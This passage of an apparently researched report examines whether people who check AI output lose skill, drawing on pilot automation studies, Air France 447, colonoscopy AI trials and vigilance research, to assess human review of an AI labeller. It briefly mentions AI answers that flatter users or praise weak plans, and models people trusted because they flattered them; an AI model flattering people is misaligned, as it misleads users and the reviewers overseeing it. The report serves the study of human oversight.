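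*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, a smaller experiment by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared pilots' deviations with the maximum a licence test allows. Seven of 27 long-haul captains exceeded it, as did two of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically. But the captains were 20 years older on average, and the first officers' recent simulator sessions had included more hand-flying, so routine practice is only one possible explanation.

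Other studies fit this pattern less well. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline licence. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, an earlier report by Gillen found that pilots rated their own skills more highly than their flying justified. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% said that their hand-flying had deteriorated since they began operating highly automated aircraft, so pilots may know that their skills have declined without knowing by how much. By contrast, Puentes, in *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, compared voluntary incident reports from pilots of older and newer cockpits and found no significant difference. Voluntary reports are a weak test because they depend on what pilots notice and choose to mention, but they do come from real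 flights.

### Keeping track of the flight and finding faults

Besides steering, a pilot flying without automation has to know where the aircraft is, remember what comes next and notice when an instrument is wrong. Researchers had reason to think these abilities fade faster than steering skill. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had declined significantly.

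Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same split in pilots who had never stopped flying but had let automation do much of the work. The 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in the study averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator with a copilot who carried out routine tasks but had been told not to offer advice.

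The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but most stayed within limits when they had to do it. On the arrival, they missed 15% of their speed targets with both off and 8% under full automation, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worst in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, missing 38% of speed targets in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

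The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which follows the route and displays the aircraft's position on a map. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts, a skill they had learned early in their careers and had not practised since. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the beacon correctly, but only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the landing. Six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum height.

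Pilots made most of these mistakes because they did not look at the chart often enough, or did not work out where they were and what had to happen next, not because they forgot how the equipment worked. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot has to build a picture of the aircraft's position and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

In the last part of the experiment, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but their next actions varied more.

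| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

With the faulty altimeter, three-quarters of the pilots followed the wrong reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned height, although the cockpit had correct altimeters. With the false airspeed, 15 of the 16 slowed until a device shook the control column to warn of an approaching stall, in which the wings lose lift. Half of them triggered that warning four to 13 times before they resolved the problem.

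Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that some pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, while others let it run and lose the ability to fly without it. With only 16 pilots, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. People who find it hard to concentrate may also make more errors whatever their working habits.

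The study has no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon every week, so it shows that experienced pilots did these tasks badly, but not how well they had once done them. The contrast between manual and cognitive skills also depends partly on how they were measured. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as a speed more than 10 knots off target, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots strayed from the correct path, even slightly. Hand-flying can therefore look mostly intact in one study and eroded in the other.

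Judging a pair of answers is more like navigating by chart than holding a steady airspeed. The reviewer has to remember what the guidelines require, check plausible claims and work out what is wrong with an answer that seems odd. The pilots facing the altimeter fault were in a similar position to a reviewer who sees a mistaken AI verdict. Most of them sensed a problem, but a third did not look at the instrument that would have settled it. The smallest of these studies is therefore the most relevant to labelling, while the two larger ones mainly support the general claim that recent practice matters more than long experience.

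### What Air France 447 shows about skill

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes. All 216 passengers and 12 crew died (AeroSafety World, 2012). The accident has become a standard example of what happens when people must take back control from automation.

The *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigator, describes what happened on Air France Flight 447. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the external tubes that measure airspeed, and the displayed speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a different mode. A pilot then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, and the crew did not connect the loss of airspeed information with the relevant procedure. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the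 crew failed to recognise that the aircraft had stalled.

Two of these failures involve skill. The control inputs were a failure of hand-flying. The crew also missed a procedure that the situation did not bring to mind, which resembles what Bainbridge said about knowledge that people rarely use.

It is unclear whether the pilots had lost these skills or never learned them. AVweb lists among the causes a lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude without reliable airspeed, and an accident report cannot show how the same two people would have coped earlier in their careers. Skill decay and a training gap can lead to the same crash, but they call for different remedies, since regular practice maintains a skill that a pilot already has but does little for one that was never taught.

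The displays also contributed to the accident, because they showed the crew false speeds that better hand-flying would not have corrected. Airbus and Air France already knew that the speed probes were prone to icing and had begun to modify them, but not on this aircraft. The European regulator had recognised how serious the problem was but had decided not to make the change compulsory. BEA also examined how the cockpit presented failure messages, flight-director guidance and the stall warning. A reviewer faces a similar problem when the evidence on the screen is wrong, for example when the AI labeller has quoted an unreliable web page.

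The crew was also surprised. The autopilot disconnected in the middle of a long cruise, when they had little of the running knowledge that Bainbridge called working storage. Casner's pilots faced a comparable fault in a simulator, where they expected tests, and nearly all of them still came close to a stall. False airspeed readings are evidently difficult even for alert pilots. We can't tell from this comparison how much surprise added to the crew's difficulty.

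AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) notes that the captain had left the cockpit before the accident sequence began, so the two copilots had to work out between them what was happening and who should do what. Casner's experiment did not test this kind of coordination, because his copilot could not give advice. FlightGlobal remarked that the official verdict gave "causes" in the plural, and it is best to see the crash as having several. The accident is consistent with Bainbridge's argument but does not establish it.

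### Regulators ask for practice

Aviation rules treat some skills as more perishable than others. According to Casner and colleagues, American pilots may still fly by sight after almost two years without flying, as long as they carry no passengers, but they lose the right to fly on instruments after six months. These limits were meant for people who had stopped flying, though, and an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on easily meets them.

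*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) traces how American authorities responded to the problem of pilots who mostly monitor. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pointed to a rise in manual handling errors, warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills, and encouraged airlines to include hand-flying in ordinary flights and in training. Later that year a joint working group of government and industry recommended that airlines give pilots opportunities to practise those skills.

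Three years later the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA had asked for more manual flying practice, but it was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

Practice without automation can be counted. Ebbatson relied on pilots' own estimates of how many approaches they had flown by hand, but he took his performance measures from simulator flight data and suggested that airlines could apply them in their routine monitoring of flight recordings. A laboratory could count unaided practice more easily, because its labelling software can record whether a reviewer saw an AI verdict before deciding.

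An airline pilot in the United States must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type during the previous 90 days. The long-haul first officers whom Haslbeck and Hoermann tested averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days. They worked for a European airline, but their average was more than twice the US minimum for landings, and they still belonged to the fleet that flew less accurately. The US rule also doesn't cover navigation and diagnosis, which gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Nuclear regulators ask for more, requiring operators to work a minimum number of shifts at the controls.

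Researchers have suggested more specific changes. Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed moving pilots between short and long routes more often, or letting them fly both. Casner and colleagues recommended regular practice in navigation and fault-finding, perhaps on cheap computer simulators. They also considered asking pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubted that people can do this reliably with a system that rarely fails.

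None of the research behind these measures followed the same pilots as their practice increased or decreased. Gan and Gan make this point about aviation and a study of doctors performing colonoscopies. The evidence for required practice therefore comes from comparing people who may differ in other ways.

### How far reviewers resemble pilots

Reviewers who judge deferred cases without seeing the AI's verdict are still exercising their own judgement, whereas a long-haul pilot on autopilot is not flying by hand at all. A reviewer who sees the verdict first is more like a pilot following a flight director, who moves the controls by hand but follows the guidance on a display. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots practised this way, with the autopilot off and the flight director on, and the researchers concluded that it probably does not keep a pilot's reading of the instruments sharp. By analogy, a reviewer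 who spends the day agreeing or disagreeing with displayed labels may be getting less practice than the number of cases suggests, although no pilot study can confirm that for labelling.

Slow recall does reviewers less harm than it does pilots, because reviewers can usually set a hard case aside. But extra time is less useful when nothing prompts the person to look. The Air France crew had a procedure for their situation but did not connect it with what they saw. Similarly, a reviewer who has forgotten that medical answers often get the dosage wrong may not think to check the dose, however long the deadline.

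Reviewers probably get worse feedback than pilots do. A pilot flying an approach sees any drift on the instruments at once and can correct it within seconds. A reviewer learns whether a label was right only if the laboratory tells them, perhaps after comparing it with a gold set. If Bainbridge is right that knowledge grows only through use and feedback, a reviewer may learn less from judging a case than a pilot does from flying an approach.

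Skill decay is also harder to detect without a fixed target. Haslbeck and Hoermann could compare each flight with an exact path. When a reviewer's preference labels drift from earlier ones, the reviewer may have become careless or developed a better idea of what a good answer looks like.

Practice should be much cheaper for a laboratory. Pilots need certified simulators, and Ebbatson had to fit his experiment into half-hour slots because several airlines shared the machine. Reviewers could practise in the ordinary labelling tool with the AI's verdict hidden. Choosing the cases is the difficult part because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. In Casner's study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings during their airline training did no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures. A reviewer who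 practises on last year's mistakes could be just as unprepared for a kind of error the current labeller has only begun to make.

Pilots must also prove that they can do the job, through a licence, a separate qualification for each aircraft type and regular checks. Those in the 57-pilot experiment had four simulator sessions a year. Reviewers of training data need no licence, and their employers decide whether to test them. Gan and Gan note that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent and trained people, but does not specify how those people should stay competent. Even formal checks miss a good deal, since the weaker fifth of Ebbatson's pilots had just passed theirs.

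The largest difference between aviation and the supervision of AI feedback is what happens after a failure. After a two-year search found the wreckage of Air France 447 on the seabed, investigators published a detailed account intended to improve safety, not to assign blame. A wrong preference label leaves no physical evidence, and no outside body investigates it. The FAA issued its 2013 alert because manual handling errors were rising. A laboratory that keeps no record of its reviewers' unaided errors would have no data to show a similar rise.

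## Whether people who judge AI output lose the skill

A reviewer comparing two AI answers has to notice things a quick reader would miss. A paragraph about a common medicine may be accurate except for a maximum dose that is twice the correct one. An answer that praises a weak business plan may be more pleasant to read than one that points out the plan loses money on every sale. An answer to a harmless question may break a written principle in passing, for example by giving out someone's private address. The reviewer also has to apply the standard consistently, giving similar answers the same verdict on different days.

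Ordinary reading habits make AI output harder to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research in which people took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and preferred and trusted models that flattered them.

Experienced reviewers might lose these abilities, and new reviewers might never acquire them. The closest evidence on loss comes from doctors who search the bowel for growths, and the closest on failure to learn comes from software engineers, though neither group was comparing AI answers.

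### Which skills fade without use

Gan and Gan cite a 1998 quantitative review by Arthur and colleagues, which found that skills decline when people stop using them, and that skills for cognitive tasks and tasks requiring accuracy decline faster than physical skills. That is a bad sign for labelling, which is mental work that depends on accuracy. The finding fits Casner's simulator study, in which Boeing 747 pilots could still steer but struggled to navigate. Gan and Gan also cite later work by Vlasblom and colleagues, which indicates that retention in safety-critical jobs depends on initial training, practice or refresher courses, and task complexity.

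The 1998 review covered skills that people had stopped using, but reviewers still judge some answers after an AI labeller takes over part of the work. Its findings apply most directly to the part they no longer do. Someone who used to read hundreds of ordinary medical answers and now sees only the ones the AI defers still practises close calls, but has stopped looking for mistakes in answers that seem fine.

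### Detection rates in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Like someone checking answers for errors, an endoscopist is looking for something easy to overlook and usually doesn't find out at the time if they miss one.

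Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared detection before and after four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on or off by date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers counted only these examinations without AI, from roughly three months on either side of the introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

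The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. Before they started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The plausible range for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the patients' age, sex and reason for referral.

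Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients. The researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

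Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the unaided doctors in those trials had already become worse at finding adenomas. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered detection rates with and without AI.

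The size of the fall varied a lot between centres. The later figures for Centres 2 and 4 are calculated from the published totals.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, working without it | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good period to be followed by a more typical one. That would explain the differences between centres better than the overall fall, since the centres weren't chosen for their high rates and none of them improved. About two-thirds of the fall came from the five women doctors, whose combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that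 could be due to chance.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to a decision aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They mention an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they merely expected AI support. That must be a change in attention, because expecting help cannot remove what someone knows. To rule out other trends, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months, which also makes it less likely that a few months of part-time AI use had reduced those skills.

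A laboratory would need to know whether its reviewers have become less careful or have forgotten what to look for. A change in working conditions might quickly restore the accuracy of reviewers who have become less careful, but those who have forgotten what to look for need retraining.

### Replies and later studies

Several doctors and researchers replied to the study in the same journal. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the doctors may have been reallocating their skills. A doctor who relies on the AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues considered this shift harmless as long as institutions maintain the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading. Levartovsky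 and Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might learn to wait for the AI's markings and never develop the search habits of the best doctors. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that evidence on trainees was scarce and described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

By contrast, a Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found that detection rates without AI did not decline. It covered 4,712 patients and 53 endoscopists at a single centre over three years. Half of the centre's examination rooms had AI, so doctors there, like those in Poland, worked both with and without it during the same period. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while those who started lower showed no significant change. However, the study was long enough that gains from ordinary experience could have hidden a modest loss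 of skill.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors without AI found more of the larger growths and more than twice as many invasive cancers. It suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. The study was not randomised, so rooms with and without AI may have received different patients despite the researchers' matching. If the letter's explanation is right, an AI labeller that flags every clumsy phrase could similarly distract a reviewer from a false claim.

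The most direct test of lasting skill loss came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori (who had also worked on the Polish study) and colleagues had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 examinations at three clinics between 2021 and 2025.

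| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish researchers had estimated a 31% fall, which is outside that range, but they were counting a different kind of growth.

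Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last measurement, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the drop in unaided detection may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. But the Japanese doctors were also still using AI, and their unaided detection did not fall. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to depend on the system, since it did not change their detection rate even when it was on.

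Of two reviews from autumn 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after AI exposure in only one study, the Polish one, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the current studies inconsistent. Together, the studies give little support to the idea that a few months with AI permanently damages an experienced person's skill, but skill could still drop temporarily while the AI remains in use. This would matter to a laboratory, because its AI labeller is never switched off for good, and the people who audit it may spend the rest of the week looking at its verdicts.

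### Learning with an AI assistant

The evidence is stronger that AI help can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used the programming language Python at least once a week for over a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several operations at once.

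After a warm-up, everyone used Trio to build two features, then took a quiz on it without AI help. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant while building the features. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reports that this was a chat assistant running on GPT-4o and that the other half had only web search and documentation.

The engineers who had used AI scored 17% lower, a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point scale according to Engineer's Codex. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of how programmers practise, puts the effect at d = 0.738, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average AI user would have scored below about 77% of the people who worked without it. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users finished slightly sooner, in a median of about 19.5 minutes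 against 23, but that difference could be chance.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. These are the quiz questions most like a reviewer's job, because an answer about medicine, like code, can look reasonable and still contain a mistake.

How the engineers used the assistant seems to have made a big difference to how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. Anthropic, where both work, says in a summary of the research that the engineers who learned more asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. Those who handed the whole task to the AI gained some speed but scored lowest. The researchers had not assigned anyone to a pattern, though, so the people who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment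 shows that having the assistant lowered quiz scores on average, but it leaves open whether someone who delegates everything would learn as much as the others if told to ask more questions.

Gan and Gan treat the experiment as evidence about how people form a skill, not as an estimate of long-term decline in checking work. The engineers spent less than half an hour on the main task, and they wrote code rather than judging it. Still, new reviewers who see the AI labeller's verdict face a similar choice. They can agree with it and move on, or work out why they would have chosen differently.

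### Why failing to learn differs from forgetting

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good.

Never-skilling is harder to detect in a group of reviewers than skill loss. When an experienced reviewer declines, the laboratory can compare their scores with their better past ones, if it kept them. A new reviewer who never learned the skill has no better scores to compare against, so their accuracy may look normal for the job. Never-skilling is also harder to fix. The Norwegian results suggest that a decline from AI use, if there is one, may reverse once the AI is removed, but removing it does not teach a novice what they missed.

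The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps more often with AI, and Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. After the AI was removed, the doctors' detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about what it had been at the start. The AI had not measurably taught them anything, but some of them did only a handful of examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a small lasting gain.

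### Reviewers who start with the hard cases

The people who review AI labels today may have learned the work by labelling everything themselves, but their replacements may never get that chance. Bainbridge similarly feared that later generations of operators would lack the skills of those who had once worked manually.

Suppose 20 people each judge 100 pairs of answers a day. Their employer introduces an AI labeller and sends people only the 15% of pairs it is unsure about, the share that went to people in the DeepMind fact-checking study. That leaves 300 pairs a day, enough work for three people. These three have seen thousands of ordinary answers and know roughly how often each kind of mistake turns up. When one of them leaves, the replacement judges just as many pairs a day but sees only pairs the AI is unsure about. Once all three have been replaced, nobody on the team has ever judged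 an ordinary pair. No individual has lost any skill, and the team's output may look the same throughout.

Experienced reviewers who dislike watching an AI labeller could leave quickly. Bainbridge described the job of an operator who only monitors as "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to gain or keep the qualities it requires. She linked low job satisfaction to absenteeism and mentioned a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Reviewers can't switch off an AI labeller in this way.

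Junior developers who use AI at work already describe something like this in interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026). One said, "I feel like I'll never be as experienced" as someone who grew up without AI. In 12 of 13 reports, the juniors no longer needed to ask about syntax, libraries or implementation, because the AI answered those questions. They still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and overall design. The questions that reach a person are now the difficult ones, like the deferred cases in a labelling queue.

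Those interviews record how people feel about their own learning, which may not match how much they know. *When the Scaffold Stays On* examined behaviour records from the competitive-programming site Codeforces. It found that newer groups of users practise differently from older ones in a way consistent with AI help, though the records do not establish that AI caused the difference. The shift came from new people joining, not from established users changing their habits. If something similar happens in labelling, a laboratory that only tracks its long-serving reviewers will not notice it.

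### What practice on hard cases can teach

Newcomers might learn well from deferred cases. Hard cases make people think, and a reviewer who settles a hundred a day gets a lot of practice. The DeepMind raters improved with practice, although they saw easy sentences as well as hard ones. Gan and Gan also cite medical education research by McGaghie and colleagues, who found that simulation with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills, so people evidently don't have to learn every skill by doing the ordinary work.

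In a simulation, a trainer can choose exercises that cover the mistakes a student needs to recognise and can explain the right answer afterwards, whereas the routing for a labelling queue picks cases according to the AI labeller's uncertainty. Gan and Gan caution that even designed exercises may not reproduce the range of cases people meet in routine work.

Feedback on close calls is also harder to learn from. A beginner who gets an easy case wrong can usually see why once someone points it out, but a close call often has no such clear explanation. A new reviewer trained only on close calls may learn to match the opinions of whoever wrote the gold set without understanding the reasons behind them.

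Reviewing deferred cases is also practice for only part of the job, because an auditor has to find the mistakes that routing never sends to the queue. A reviewer could become excellent at close calls and still accept an answer with an invented citation, because reviewing the queue gave them no practice in checking answers that look fine.

It is still unclear how much this happens among real post-training staff. The colonoscopy studies followed the same people over time, but those people were doctors. Gan and Gan propose linking records of people's work to repeated tests of their performance. A laboratory could do this by testing all its reviewers every few months on unaided cases and comparing the scores with the kinds of pairs each reviewer had judged. New reviewers would need to take the first test before they start on the queue, since otherwise nobody could tell whether they had learned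 anything from the work.

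## Checking an AI labeller that is usually right

Testing reviewers on unaided cases can show whether they are still able to judge, but not whether they will catch the AI labeller's mistakes in ordinary work. Checking a system that is nearly always right is hard in other ways. A reviewer may read hundreds of correct labels and miss the wrong one. They may examine a wrong label and accept it because the AI proposed it. Or they may doubt a label but have no evidence against it except their own opinion, which is right less often than the AI's.

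Most research on missing rare things studied people who watched instruments or searched images. The research on accepting bad suggestions is closer to post-training because it studied paid annotators checking labels they believed an AI had produced. The lack of a standard is mainly a logical problem, though one of the annotation experiments shows how a standard can be lost.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

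According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his later experiments, people watched for occasional brief signals, such as a double step by the pointer of a clock-like device. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth's participants caught fewer signals after the first half hour, a decline now called the vigilance decrement. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decrement, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

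Bainbridge concluded from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, so automatic alarms have to look for unlikely faults. Somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could likewise click "approve" on one label after another without checking them.

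The half-hour limit fits radar better than labelling, because Mackworth's signals were gone almost at once, whereas a wrong label stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the early studies that detection doesn't decline over time when signals stay in view. But Bainbridge also claimed that operators will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. That claim is about what people expect to find, and it doesn't depend on how long a signal lasts.

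### Searching for rare targets

Experiments on visual search have measured how expectation affects what people miss. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search several hundred images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a version with several kinds of target, they missed 11% of the kind that appeared in 44% of images and 52% of the kind that appeared in 1%. A reviewer could likewise be good at catching common labelling errors and still miss most errors of a rare kind.

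*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* examined much rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted those only 27% of the time. They spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases. Game players have little at stake, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same weakness in radiologists and airport security officers.

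People might miss rare targets because they have become worse at seeing them, or because they have become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. It starts from the hit rate, which is the share of faulty cases a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases they flag by mistake. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve, and the sensitivity index is

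d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A second measure, the criterion c, is higher when the checker wants stronger evidence before flagging anything:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty labels and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12, and a criterion of 0.22. If they become more reluctant to flag labels, and flag only 50% of faulty ones and 1.7% of sound ones, their d′ is still 2.12 but their criterion rises to 1.06. They can still tell good labels from bad ones as well as before, but they now miss 50% of the faulty labels instead of 20%.

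*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people raised their criterion for reporting one by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity (d′) did not change significantly. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices. The average effect is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, and the researchers could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the rare targets appeared in 2–5% of images, far more often than an excellent AI labeller would make errors.

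Raising the criterion is partly sensible. If one label in 1,000 is faulty, the reviewer in the example would raise about 100 false alarms per 1,000 labels at the lower criterion and about 17 at the higher one. A reviewer whose colleagues have to investigate every flag has a good reason to flag fewer labels.

Some of the apparent caution may be inattention. Klein and Feltmate note that a person who stops looking for a while reports fewer real targets and raises fewer false alarms, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a change in criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often the minds of 60 people drifted during a search and attributed most of the misses to this.

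Feedback also affects how readily people report targets. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, people became more reluctant to report them when they learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that "nothing there" was correct. Without such feedback the shift was smaller, and in some recent experiments it disappeared. Reviewers rarely hear whether each label was right, so they may be less prone to this reluctance than people in a typical experiment.

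Working without feedback can also distort judgment in the opposite direction. When people sort items into categories and one category becomes rarer, they tend to stretch it to cover milder cases. An auditor who sees almost only good labels might begin to mark a slightly stiff sentence as an error. This effect has appeared mainly in sorting tasks and has been inconsistent in visual search.

### Reading at one's own pace

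Comparing two written answers is a different task from watching a pointer or searching an X-ray, and nobody in these experiments checked text for rare errors. Detecting phishing emails would be a natural test, since people read email at their own speed and few of the messages they receive are malicious. In *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, participants could take as long as they liked over each message, but half of the messages were phishing. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic proportion would have required people to read far more emails.

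Vigilance research gives some reason to expect readers to do better than radar operators. An analysis by Raja Parasuraman in the 1970s found that people lost sensitivity during a watch only when events came at least once every 2.5 seconds or so and each event had to be compared with a standard held in memory. Reviewers work far more slowly. A later analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity in a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect of 0.71 across 138 conditions. However, only four of those conditions used letters, digits or other symbols at a slow pace, the combination closest to reading.

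Rare-target misses are a bigger worry for text because they occur with images that stay in view, as text does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this distinction for medical screening, where the image remains until the expert chooses to move on. But people with unlimited time don't necessarily use it. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account of visual search in which people need more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and must also decide when to stop looking. A reviewer checking an answer with ten factual claims also has to decide when to stop. After a week in which every claim they looked up was correct, they may look up two and approve the rest.

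Slowing people down has had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one research group tried seven ways of reducing rare-target misses, including forcing people to respond more slowly. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. (Seeded errors in a labelling queue use a similar idea.) But Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the shift in criterion.

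Changing the question has also helped. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants picked the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not the target was there, and misses fell dramatically. This supports the view that people can often see the rare target but set the wrong threshold for reporting it.

So the half-hour limit probably matters little for a reviewer reading at their own pace. Missing rare errors is a more serious risk, although its size for text is unknown. Text may even be worse than images in one respect, because a wrong dose looks like any other number, while a gun in a suitcase has a recognisable shape.

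### Checking figures that came from "the AI"

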